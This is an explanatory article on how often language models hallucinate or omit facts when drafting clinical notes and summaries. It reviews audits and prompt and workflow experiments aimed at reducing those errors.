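# Reducing hallucination and omission in text written by language models for medicine, law and other high-stakes work

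## What counts as a hallucination or an omission, and how often they occur

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, or part of a word, based on patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Hospitals and clinics use these models to draft visit notes and discharge summaries and to extract facts from patient records, and lawyers use them for research. The text must be faithful to its source, such as the transcript of a consultation, a patient's record or a court's judgment.

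A hallucination is a statement in a model's draft that the source does not support, and an omission is a relevant fact in the source that the draft leaves out. Both can do harm. For example, a doctor may withhold a drug the patient needs because a note lists an allergy the patient does not have, or prescribe something dangerous because the note leaves out a real allergy.

Few hospitals or law firms can retrain a model, but they can change much of what surrounds it, from the instructions it receives to the checks on the finished text. Researchers have tested many such changes.

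### From source to signature

An AI scribe, which drafts a clinician's note from the speech in a consultation, goes through most of the steps that any drafting system needs. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, a scribe usually records the speech, transcribes it and generates a summary from the transcript, often to a template. Some products also use the patient's existing record, attach clinical codes, write referral letters or fill in fields in the record.

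Inside the product, software combines the source with a prompt (the written instruction for the model) and sends both to the model, which returns a draft. Other software, or a second model, may then compare the draft with the source. Finally, the clinician reads, corrects and signs the draft.

Some errors arise in the transcript, before the language model writes anything. If the speech recognition software gets a drug's name wrong, the model may copy the error into the patient's note, and comparing the note with the transcript will not reveal it.

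The methods for reducing hallucination and omission without retraining act at different points along this path:

| Where it acts | Method | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Structured prompt | Divides the instruction into set parts, typically the task, a template of headings and rules of style |
| Generation | Task decomposition | Splits one writing task into several model calls or stages, for example listing the facts first and writing the note second |
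| Generation | Tool call (function call) | The model produces output in a fixed format that asks other software to act, such as fetching a laboratory value, or that passes data to it |
| Form of the output | Schema | Describes formally which fields the output must have and which values each may take |
| Form of the output | Constrained decoding | Software permits the model only those words or symbols that keep the output within the schema |
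| Form of the output | Escape value | Gives the model a permitted answer such as "not mentioned", "insufficient evidence" or null (an empty value) when the source has nothing to offer |
| Draft | Self-revision | A model criticises and rewrites text that it or another model produced |
| Draft or finished text | LLM judge | A language model compares the output with its source and reports errors |

A check can also be wrong. Its false-alarm rate is the share of error-free items that it flags, and a high rate wastes the time of the people who review the flags. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that LLM judges are much better at confirming what a note contains than at detecting what it lacks.

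The person who signs the record is the final safeguard. NHS England tells organisations to make sure that users review and approve any output before anything further happens with it. According to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026), clinicians also keep full responsibility for the record's accuracy. But they may not all check the output equally closely. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor and colleagues (2026) followed 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used a scribe during July and August 2024. Across the 960 notes with editing data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, and they left 143 notes (14.9%) exactly as the scribe had written them. Some of those notes presumably needed no correction, but the average share of words changed by each physician ranged from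 1.9% to 69.3%, a wide range for people using the same product.

### Precision and recall

Researchers often divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something the source does not contain. A related distinction is between fabrications, which the model invents, and hallucinations that reverse or misplace a true fact. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, gives examples of both. In one consultation, the patient's name was inaudible on the recording and the scribe fabricated one, calling the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In another, the scribe misplaced a true fact by attributing a grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother.

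A major error is a hallucination or omission that could change diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. In one such error from the same audit, a patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies inaudibly, and the scribe recorded a definite allergy to aspirin, a drug that doctors give for a suspected heart attack.

Two fractions measure the two kinds of error:

*Factual precision = statements in the output that the source supports ÷ all statements in the output*

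*Factual recall = relevant source facts that the output contains ÷ all relevant facts in the source*

Suppose a consultation contains 20 relevant facts and the model writes a note of 16 statements. The consultation supports 15 of the statements, each covering a different relevant fact. The note therefore has one hallucination and five omissions. Its precision is 15/16, or about 94%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%.

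Now let the same model write a shorter note and a longer one. The numbers here are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Note | Statements | Supported | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 | 8 | 100% | 40% |
| Original | 16 | 15 | 94% | 75% |
| Long | 24 | 18 | 75% | 90% |

A model that includes only what the source states most plainly has few chances to hallucinate, but it omits a lot. When prompted for full coverage, it includes more of the facts, along with details that the source barely supports or does not support at all.

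Longer notes are more likely to contain a hallucination, even when precision is the same. If each statement independently has a one-in-sixteen chance of being a hallucination, about 64% of 16-statement notes will contain at least one, against about 40% of 8-statement notes. Counting the notes with an error makes the shorter ones look safer, although the model is no more accurate and recall has roughly halved. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without an omission rate.

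### How often errors occur

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, drew 100 adult visits at random from about 202,000 eligible ones at the University of California, San Francisco. They gave GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo the emergency doctor's note, typically about 800 words long, and a prompt of a few sentences asking for a discharge summary that added nothing that was not in the note. Two emergency medicine residents independently compared each summary with the note and settled disagreements by consensus or with a senior physician's help.

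Of the GPT-4 summaries, 42% contained a hallucination, 47% omitted something clinically relevant, and only 33% had no errors. The researchers counted inaccuracies separately. In 10% of summaries, GPT-4 misreported information that was correct in the note, for instance by describing a negative examination as positive. These cases also count as hallucinations under the broader definition above, so between 42% and 52% of summaries contained at least one.

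Williams and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is several generations behind what a hospital can buy at the end of 2026, so the 42% figure is not a sound estimate for current systems.

Their breakdown of the errors is less outdated. Of the 48 hallucinations they sorted by type, 15 arose because the university had redacted identifying details when preparing the notes for the study, and GPT-4 filled in the blanks. In another 11, GPT-4 added specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged, and in 7 it added advice on when to return to the emergency department. Such advice was often sensible for the patient's condition but was not in the note. When the researchers excluded errors caused by the redactions and the follow-up advice, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%. Most omissions were from the physical examination, where GPT-4 left out findings such as a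 laceration or a heart murmur.

Most of the errors were minor. A senior emergency physician rated their potential harm at an average of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7, and only three scored 4 or more. In one of the three, GPT-4 filled in a redaction by attributing a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. The other two were omissions. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's stroke response, and another left out a measurement of eye pressure.

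GPT-4's summaries were much shorter than GPT-3.5-turbo's, at a median of 235 words against about 370, yet fewer of them contained hallucinations (42% against 64%) and slightly fewer contained omissions (47% against 50%). A better model can therefore reduce both errors, and the trade-off between them applies mainly when the same model writes more or less.

The most detailed count for products now on sale comes from an audit by Fox and colleagues. They ran 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes, most of them in August 2026. None of the scribes received a patient record. The consultations included 57 recorded UK primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 simulated US outpatient visits, and 40 scenarios written by the audit team, 30 of which had details planted to provoke errors.

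Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, checked every note for errors twelve times, eleven times looking for one particular kind of failure and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors, of which 5,898 passed its own filter for importance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each read the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute every candidate they defensibly could, and GPT-5.4 broke ties. This left 618 findings, which represent about 265 distinct errors because several passes could report the same one.

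The surviving findings were in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The largest group concerned allergies and medication lists, and the next largest was invented names and sexes. Two of the products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. A scribe connected to a patient's record might have avoided the invented identities and some of the invented dates. Without those two groups, the share of notes with findings falls to 24.8%.

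Two clinicians checked samples of the candidate errors without knowing which ones the models had accepted. A physician among the authors confirmed 20 of 21 accepted candidates, and a clinician not otherwise involved in the study confirmed 12 of 12. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be genuine errors. Either the models rejected many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with any suggested error they are shown. Fox and colleagues concede that the samples cannot distinguish between these explanations.

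Researchers at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, ran the audit, and they stand to gain if buyers worry about scribe errors. They used none of their own products in the measurement, and they released their prompts, the models' verdicts and the evidence from the transcripts, but not the notes. They had no notes by human clinicians for the same consultations, so the audit cannot show whether a scribe makes more errors than a doctor writing the notes would.

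Evidence from live use gives lower figures. Taylor and colleagues asked physicians at Davis to rate drafts from their own visits. Across 356 drafts, the physicians reported omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5%, and errors they thought posed a serious risk if left uncorrected in 5.3%. Tests of whole products give much higher figures. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined the province's procurement of scribes and reported that evaluators found inaccuracies in notes from most of the 20 approved vendors. Nine vendors' products hallucinated patient information and 17 missed key details about mental health, according to the news report *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) describes hallucinations that included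 referrals for therapy and orders for blood tests that nobody had mentioned in the simulated consultations.

### Why the published rates disagree

The figures of 42%, 31.3%, 11.5% and nine products in twenty can't be compared directly, because the researchers counted different things by different rules. Comparisons are much more reliable within a single study, where the same reviewers apply the same rules to two prompts or two models.

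Changing only the unit of counting can move an error rate from the low single digits to a third or more. In the largest sentence-by-sentence study, 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained a hallucination, and 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts contained something the note left out. Those rates come from the prompt experiments described in the next section. If each note had 30 sentences and errors were independent, a rate of 1.47% per sentence would put a hallucination in about 36% of notes. Real errors cluster, so the true share would be lower. In the census of three scribes, for example, the median note had no verified error and the worst had 18. The unit also affects omission figures. Fox and colleagues report that omissions made up 23.1% of their verified errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits. But the share of their notes with an omission was 15.4%, close to the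 18% at Davis.

The strictness of the review matters even more. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of their notes again, changing only the instruction. Instead of refuting whatever it could, the model now had to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of candidates upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one upheld error rose from 27.8% under the original panel to 96.5%. The choice of model mattered too. Under the original instruction to refute, GPT-5.5 alone flagged 54.8% of the notes and Claude Opus 5 alone flagged 27.8%.

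Human reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were real. Their agreement scored 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers seem to agree more after practice with shared definitions. In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026), reviewers annotated 36 discharge summaries from Geneva's university hospitals using a list of 14 kinds of failure, and they agreed more in the second round than in the first.

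Reviewers also have to decide how much inference a source can support. For example, a model may write "likely peptic ulcer disease" when a patient describes burning pain in the upper abdomen and takes antacids, but the doctor never names a diagnosis. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group of the scribe vendor Augnito, reports scores for notes from 100 consultations under two rules. An LLM judge that accepted only what was explicitly stated marked 35.2% of the content as hallucinated. A second judge, which accepted reasonable clinical inference and could look up medical terms and drug names, marked 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%.

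The paper concludes that the strict rule measures an artefact. That is persuasive for synonyms and brand names, where the strict judge was wrong, but less so for diagnoses. A reader of the record will assume that the doctor made the diagnosis, and a plausible guess by the model is harder to spot at sign-off than an absurd one. A vendor also has an interest in the lower number.

Counting omissions also requires judging which facts are relevant. At San Francisco, the two residents initially agreed about omissions 91.9% of the time and about hallucinations 93.6% of the time. At Davis, an omission was anything the physician would have included when writing the note unaided, so the count depended on personal habit. Reviewers must also decide whether a fact in the wrong section counts as missing. Fox and colleagues' panel decided that it does not. Of the 40 rejected omission candidates that Fox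 and colleagues examined, the panel had rejected 10 because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

Many studies avoid these judgements by comparing the model's text with one that a clinician wrote for the same patient. They treat everything the clinician included as relevant and mark the model down for anything else it includes. This method assumes that the clinician and the model worked from the same material, which is false for discharge summaries. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to break physicians' summaries of 200 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of patient records, into 33,522 separate facts. A search of the earlier notes from each admission found support for only 18.8% of these facts, compared with 65.4% of the facts in summaries that the model Llama-3.3-70B wrote from those notes.

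The physicians did not make up the rest, since a discharge summary also contains decisions made on the day of discharge, such as a medication change or follow-up plan, and things the doctor learned by talking to the patient or colleagues. The 18.8% may also be somewhat low, because the checker had to find full support for each fact in a single chunk of the notes, so a fact that draws on two chunks would fail. Public reference notes also contain plain errors, which are covered in the section on fact lists.

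A model's score depends heavily on which text it is measured against. Dua and colleagues' counts imply that Llama-3.3-70B's summaries covered about 8% of all the facts in the physicians' summaries, but 33% of those that the earlier notes supported. About 40% of the model's own facts were correct when measured against the physicians' summaries, and 65% when measured against the notes. A model that recovered every supported fact the physicians had chosen would still reach a recall of only 18.8% against their summaries, and could raise it only by guessing what the physicians had decided.

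## Eighteen prompt and workflow experiments on clinical notes

The sentence-level rates of 1.47% and 3.45% come from Tortus AI, a London company whose software writes clinical notes. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 experiments at the company. In most of them, the researchers kept the model and the consultations the same, changed the prompt or the workflow, and had doctors count the errors in the resulting notes. All the researchers worked for Tortus, so they had an interest in showing that it could make its notes safe, but they also reported several changes that made the notes worse.

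### How the doctors counted errors

The transcripts came from PriMock57, a public collection of 57 mock primary care consultations, and an experiment normally used 25 of them. The model was the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word, was set to zero, so it would write nearly the same note every time it got the same input.

Fifty doctors reviewed the notes on CREOLA, a platform the company built for the purpose. Two doctors reviewed each note. They checked every sentence of the note against the transcript and marked a hallucination where they found no evidence for it. They marked an omission wherever a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript had no counterpart in the note. To speed up these checks, the platform highlighted the closest matches in the other document. Reviewers graded each error as major or minor. A senior clinician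 with more than 20 years of experience settled disagreements.

Doctors had to pass a questionnaire on the method before taking part, and the company paid them £5 per note. With two reviewers per note, that comes to about £250 per experiment, plus the senior clinicians' time. A hospital or vendor could afford to test a prompt this way before using it. The review could have been more independent, since two of the authors reviewed all the annotations and the article does not mention hiding from reviewers which prompt had produced a note.

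The experiments fall into these groups. SOAP is a standard layout for clinical notes: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (findings from examinations and tests), Assessment and Plan.

| Experiments | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 | The prompts the product used before the study |
| 4 | The original SOAP prompt with a better format for medications |
| 3, 7, 8 | Successive versions of a structured prompt |
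| 5 | Extracting a list of facts before writing the note |
| 6, 9, 10, 11 | Function calls that return the note as labelled fields |
| 14, 15 | A second model call that revises the note |
| 16 | A new template-driven method |
| 17 | Notes written by clinicians |
| 18 | Consultations from ACI-Bench, another public dataset |

The article's summary of its methods does not describe Experiments 12 and 13.

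### What the errors looked like

Across all the experiments, reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%). They marked 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as omitted. Asgari and colleagues sorted the hallucinations into four types, and in a 2024 preprint of the paper Asgari and colleagues give examples of each:

| Type | Number | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
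| Fabrication | 82 (43%) | Invents something that is not in the transcript | An urgent referral to the emergency department that nobody had mentioned (major) |
| Negation | 56 (29%) | Denies a relevant fact | "No other significant symptoms", although the patient had reported tiredness and feeling hot (major) |
| Contextual | 33 (17%) | Mixes up separate topics | Exposure to mould and dust at work, when the exposure was at home (minor) |
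| Causality | 20 (10%) | Supplies a cause that nobody stated | Chest pain that was "possibly stress related", when the doctor had not linked it to stress (major) |

The types overlap. The preprint lists one sentence, about a chronic cough "possibly exacerbated by smoking", as both a fabrication and an assumed cause. Reviewers are most likely to disagree about the causality type, since some would accept such a link as reasonable clinical inference.

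Reviewers graded 84 of the 191 hallucinations (44%) as major, but only 286 of the 1,712 omissions (16.7%). This is partly because major hallucinations were most common in the Plan section, which tells colleagues and the patient what to do next, so someone may act directly on an invented instruction. Negations worried the researchers most, because they contradict what was said in the consultation and someone who reads only the note cannot tell which version is true.

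An omission more often leaves the rest of the note accurate. One minor omission was whether a patient could still taste food. Other omissions were dangerous. One note left out that a patient with chest pain smoked two packs of cigarettes a day, and another left out the advice to call straight back if a pregnancy test was positive. Of the major omissions, 55% concerned the patient's current problem, 35% concerned medical, medication, family or social history, and 10% concerned explanations and plans.

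Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm. That is true of individual errors, but omissions were so much more common that they made up more than three quarters of the major errors. The average note had about 0.64 major omissions and 0.19 major hallucinations.

The two headline percentages also have different denominators. A typical transcript had 110 sentences and a typical note 29. Many transcript sentences were presumably greetings, repetition and small talk, which no note should contain, so the 3.45% figure does not imply a recall of 96.55%. If a third of the transcript sentences held a relevant fact, omitting 3.45% of all sentences would mean omitting about 10% of the relevant ones.

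The 1.47% figure is also easy to misread. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. This study is at the bottom of that range, but much of the spread probably reflects different units. *CuraView* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations in discharge summaries, argues that errors per document measure risk in those summaries better than a rate per sentence. The notes in this study averaged 0.42 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted sentences per note.

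The averages also don't describe any one system. They pool good prompts with bad ones, and they seem to include the notes that clinicians wrote and a set that contained errors from the start, since 18 experiments of 25 notes each add up to the full 450. Experiment 5 alone accounts for 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Comparisons between experiments are more useful than the averages.

### Revising the structured prompt

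The structured prompts had three parts. The base told the model what its task was and what it must not do, the template set out the headings of the note, and the style section gave rules for wording and format. Experiment 3 used the first version and Experiment 8 a later one. All three parts changed between them:

| Part | Experiment 3 | Experiment 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Tells the model that it is "highly accurate" and that its decisions are "life or death" | Neither phrase |
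| Base | Forbids linking a cause to a condition unless the physician did so | No such rule |
| Base | Asks for "[NOT MENTIONED]" where the transcript has nothing | The same, plus an instruction to leave out any section without information |
| Template | General headings, such as history, observations and plan | SOAP headings, most with a description of what belongs under them |
| Template | No problem list | A numbered problem list, with each problem's status given as active, suspected, confirmed, past or unknown |
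| Style | Three rules: first person, "ultra concise", bullet points | Ten rules, including to record all important negatives, state whether the patient has drug allergies, keep quantities, and give each medicine's dose, frequency and indication |

The article reports that major hallucinations fell by 75%, major omissions by 58% and minor omissions by 35%. The preprint also reports that minor hallucinations rose from 5 to 7. Total hallucinations therefore barely fell, from 9 to 8, while total omissions fell from 138 to 84.

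The paper gives no significance test for this comparison, but the counts allow a simple one. Suppose the two prompts were equally prone to error. Each of the five major hallucinations would then be as likely to turn up under one prompt as under the other, like the toss of a coin. Five tosses split at least as unevenly as four to one about 38% of the time. The same calculation for each kind of error gives:

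| Error | Experiment 3 | Experiment 8 | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Minor hallucinations | 5 | 7 | 0.77 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 74 | 0.004 |

There is therefore fairly good evidence that the revised prompt reduced omissions, but almost none that it reduced hallucinations. The 75% fall in hallucinations was a difference of only three sentences across 25 notes.

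Even the result for omissions is weaker than 0.02 suggests, because the calculation treats errors as independent, and in practice they cluster within notes. If the model misjudges what a consultation was mainly about, that one mistake may cause it to leave out half a dozen related facts. If the major omissions always came in pairs, the comparison would be 12 against 5, and the probability would rise from 0.02 to about 0.14. A test based on the change in each consultation would account for this clustering, but the article reports only totals for these two prompts.

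Asgari and colleagues say they aimed to alter one parameter at a time, but they seem to have counted the whole prompt as one parameter. They attribute the improvement to structured prompting, including the new style rules and the "unknown" status. The template and the base changed as well, so the data cannot show which change to the prompt produced the improvement.

The rule about negatives is one of the more plausible explanations for the fall in omissions. Doctors ask many questions to which the answer is no, and a summary can easily leave those answers out. One of the preprint's examples of a major omission is a patient's statement that they had no allergies. The longer template may also have helped by listing details to look for, such as a patient's occupation or travel history.

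When the researchers removed the "life or death" warning, major errors did not rise. This doesn't prove that such warnings are useless, since the other changes could have offset the removal, but the study gives no support for including them.

### Telling the model to write "not mentioned"

Both prompts included the instruction to write "[NOT MENTIONED]", so it cannot explain the difference between them. Experiment 8 added a narrower option, "unknown", for the status of a problem on the list. No pair of experiments in the article compares a prompt that allows "not mentioned" with an otherwise identical one that does not.

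There are still good reasons for the instruction. A template with a heading for allergies pushes the model to write something under it, and "not mentioned" gives it something true to write. The later section on output forms covers what happens when a required field has no such option. The phrase also shows the clinician that the subject never came up, whereas a missing heading could also mean that the model omitted it.

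However, "not mentioned" and "no" are clinically different. If the patient said they had no allergies, the note should record that, and "allergies: not mentioned" would be a false statement about the consultation as well as an omission. The rule about negatives and the "not mentioned" instruction therefore work best together. Experiment 8 also gave conflicting instructions for sections without information, asking the model both to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" and to omit the section. Its rule to "always" document whether drug allergies are present also risks a false statement, because some consultations never cover allergies.

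Current models use such a value when writing notes, perhaps too often. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), a leading commercial-scale model filled in an average of 3.44 placeholders per note, such as "Past Medical History: Not documented". A small model trained on notes from the same collection wrote none. For the one consultation printed in full, both models' notes had a perfect score for factual accuracy, so the placeholders brought no visible gain there. A few such lines per note are a minor burden, but clinicians who see them dozens of times a day may stop reading them.

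### Extracting the facts first

In Experiment 5, GPT-4 first broke the transcript down into short, separate facts and then wrote the note from them. The researchers call this atomisation. It is an appealing idea, because a list of facts is easier to check than a paragraph and the model can concentrate on one task at a time. The results were much worse than with Experiment 3's prompt:

| Error | Experiment 3 | Experiment 5 |
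|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 25 |
| Minor hallucinations | 5 | 29 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 47 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 188 |

The coin-toss calculation gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000 for a split as uneven as 4 against 25, and about 1 in 100 for 24 against 47. Even with considerable clustering, the first split would be unlikely to arise by chance. Major errors also increased relative to Experiment 1, which used the product's original prompt. The researchers considered the change too harmful to be worth a full safety assessment.

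The article does not analyse why this happened. One likely reason is that errors accumulate. The second step cannot recover a fact that the first step missed if it works only from the list, and any fact that the first step gets wrong looks as reliable as the rest. Splitting a conversation into short facts also removes the connections between them. Suppose a patient has had a cough for three weeks and has been breathless for two. A list containing "cough", "breathlessness" and "started two weeks ago" does not show which symptom the date belongs to, so the writing step may attach it to the cough.

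The transcripts may have made extraction harder. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports extracting fact sheets from all 57 PriMock57 consultations with a prompt that had worked well on scripted dialogues. After a round of revision, 19 of the sheets (33.3%) still had material problems, compared with 6% for ACI-Bench. The causes included speech recognition errors and conversational filler. Four targeted corrections to the prompt reduced the number to 13. A fact-extraction step tuned on clean text may therefore fail on recordings of real speech.

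A newer study suggests that Experiment 5 was a poor version of a workable idea. In *ASCRIBE*, Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to list the facts in Thai outpatient consultations before writing a SOAP note. For each fact, the model had to quote brief supporting evidence from the transcript and assign one of six levels of clinical significance, from "diagnosis-impacting" to "irrelevant". It then wrote the note in the same pass, with both the transcript and the list in its context.

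The researchers compared this with a standard prompt and with a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks the model to reason step by step in its own way. These are the results for 44 real consultations from a Thai clinic, as scored by LLM judges:

| Model | Prompt | Note statements supported | Reference facts covered | Important reference facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 92.5% | 55.7% | 64.3% |
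| GPT-5.4 | Chain of thought | 93.3% | 58.6% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Fact list | 98.3% | 62.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Standard | 86.6% | 51.6% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chain of thought | 84.7% | 52.0% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fact list | 89.2% | 58.4% | 67.9% |

Precision and recall both improved, so the fact list did more than change the length of the notes. Both measures also rose for both models on a second set of 50 consultations, mostly by smaller amounts. With a much smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, precision on the clinic's consultations fell slightly while recall rose.

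The recall figures probably overstate the method's performance. Kalavantavanich and colleagues used another model to produce the reference facts, and it followed the method's own definitions of a fact and its significance. A note written from a list of facts that follows the same definitions will match the reference facts better. The precision figures do not have this problem, because the judge compared each statement with the transcript. However, the researchers validated their judges against only one physician.

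The two studies differ in the model, the language, the required evidence, the significance ratings and access to the transcript while writing. Access to the transcript seems the most important difference, since it lets the model recover a fact that the list missed or restore a fact's context, but nobody appears to have tested its effect separately. Other multi-step workflows have also helped, including those for hospital summaries in a later section.

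Asgari and colleagues describe Experiment 5's extraction prompt as a chain-of-thought prompt, and other research has found that free-form reasoning can introduce errors into clinical text. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) looked for hallucinations in models' reasoning before they answered questions about patient records. An LLM judge reported hallucination rates of 7.7% for GPT-4o, 23.1% for Qwen2.5-72B and 25.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. Such errors can end up in the answer if the model relies on its reasoning.

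The problem persists with newer models. Faisal (2026), in *When Reasoning Hurts*, had three models write SOAP notes for 326 consultations with their built-in reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on lowered GPT-5.4's average score, on a scale of 1 to 5, from 4.10 to 3.28 with one LLM judge and from 4.70 to 3.62 with another. The other two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-E4B, barely changed under the first judge and improved slightly under the second. Only ten of the consultations came from PriMock57, and no clinicians rated the notes.

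### Function calls and fixed fields

Electronic health records often need information in particular fields, so the researchers also tried function calls. GPT-4 had to identify the patient's separate problems and fill in the same fields for each. It returned the result in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that other software can read.

The first attempt, Experiment 6, had few hallucinations but omitted a great deal:

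| Error | Experiment 6 | Experiment 11 |
|---|---|---|
| All hallucinations | 4 | 3 |
| Major omissions | 61 | 0 |
| Minor omissions | 130 | 54 |

Experiment 6, which used a fixed format, had more than twice as many major omissions as Experiment 3, which asked for an ordinary note, but fewer than half as many hallucinations. The Experiment 6 prompt said it was "VITAL" to include every property in the schema, but a model can fill in every field and still leave out most of what belongs there.

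Experiment 9 added 11 style rules, ten of them from Experiment 8. The article's printed prompts for Experiments 9 and 10 differ only trivially in punctuation, so any real change between the two must have been elsewhere, perhaps in the schema. In Experiment 11, the model was told to concentrate on key clinical problems, meaning the presenting complaint or complaints, and could use only four headings: description of problem, history, examination and comments.

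The fall from 61 major omissions to none is too large to put down to chance. Clustering also matters less here, because even if all 61 omissions were in ten of the 25 notes, the chance of all ten improving by luck would be about 1 in 500. The true rate under Experiment 11 may still be above zero, since an error that occurs in about 11% of notes has about a 1 in 20 chance of not appearing in a sample of 25.

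Omissions fell sharply both times that nearly the same style rules were added, once to a prompt for an ordinary SOAP note and once to a function call. This is the closest thing to a replication within the study, and it makes the style rules a more convincing explanation for the drop than the SOAP headings or the problem list, which the function-call prompts did not have. But other things also changed in both cases, and the experiments cannot show which of the rules mattered.

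Asgari and colleagues name Experiments 8 and 11 as their two best. Experiment 11 had fewer total omissions than Experiment 8 (54 against 84) and fewer hallucinations (3 against 8), but two of its hallucinations were major, compared with one in Experiment 8. With counts this small, a difference of one major hallucination is not meaningful. The difference in major omissions (none against ten) is more substantial, but it would also be unremarkable if the ten came from only two or three notes.

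### Revision, a new template method and clinicians' own notes

Experiment 14 added two things to Experiment 11: a second call to the model to review and refine the note, and an "unknown" option for missing details. Again, more than one thing changed. In Experiment 15, the researchers gave the reviser a "Bad SOAP" note that contained hallucinations and omissions, to see how many it would fix.

The article's main text gives no error counts for either experiment. Since it lists Experiments 8 and 11 as the two with the fewest errors, the extra pass evidently did not produce a clear overall improvement on Experiment 11, which had only three hallucinations and no major omissions and so left little room for improvement. Experiment 15 was the better test of whether a model can find and repair errors. The section on self-revision covers later experiments elsewhere that examine that question in more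 detail.

Experiment 16 used a new template-driven method meant to produce customised notes. It led to more major hallucinations and more minor omissions than Experiment 8. The article again gives no counts in its main text, so it is hard to say how much worse the notes were, but the result shows that a template is not enough to keep a note accurate.

For Experiment 17, members of the company's clinical team wrote notes from the transcripts, and reviewers marked them the same way as the model's. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's. This shows that human notes are not an error-free standard, but it also complicates the paper's claim that careful engineering can bring a model's error rates below human ones.

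That claim rests mainly on an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues, who found about one error and four omissions in each human-written note. Experiment 8 had about 0.3 hallucinations and 3.4 omissions per note, and Experiment 11 had 0.1 and 2.2. These rates are lower than the human ones, but different reviewers counted them under different rules. Experiment 17 avoids this problem, and there the clinicians omitted less. *CuraView* cites an evaluation of discharge summaries in which model drafts averaged 2.91 distinct errors, compared with 1.82 in those by physicians.

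The error rates of the two best prompts are also probably too low, because the researchers chose these prompts from a long series after refining them on the same 25 consultations. Some of their apparent advantage will be luck, and some will come from rules that happen to suit those consultations. Testing the prompts on the other 32 consultations in PriMock57 would have given a fairer estimate. Experiment 18 did use a different dataset, but the article's main text does not include the error counts from that experiment.

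### Whether the results apply to current models

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 is well over three years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of these prompts on a current model with clinicians counting the errors. The closest work on fact extraction is by Kalavantavanich and colleagues. Faisal used newer models on some of the same consultations, but tested reasoning and example notes and kept the other instructions almost the same.

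The exact prompts may not carry over to other models. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found that prompt design was crucial to note quality, but that different models gave different results with the same prompt. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, the larger model used the requested headings in all 248 of its notes, while the small model, which had learned different headings during training, did not follow the request in any of its 250.

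More instructions do not always help either. *Speech-to-SOAP* (2026) tested prompts for a system that writes notes directly from audio. The system consistently scored lower with a more complex system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's request) than with a simple one. But Experiment 8's prompt was much longer than Experiment 3's and produced fewer omissions, so length alone is a poor guide to how well a prompt will work.

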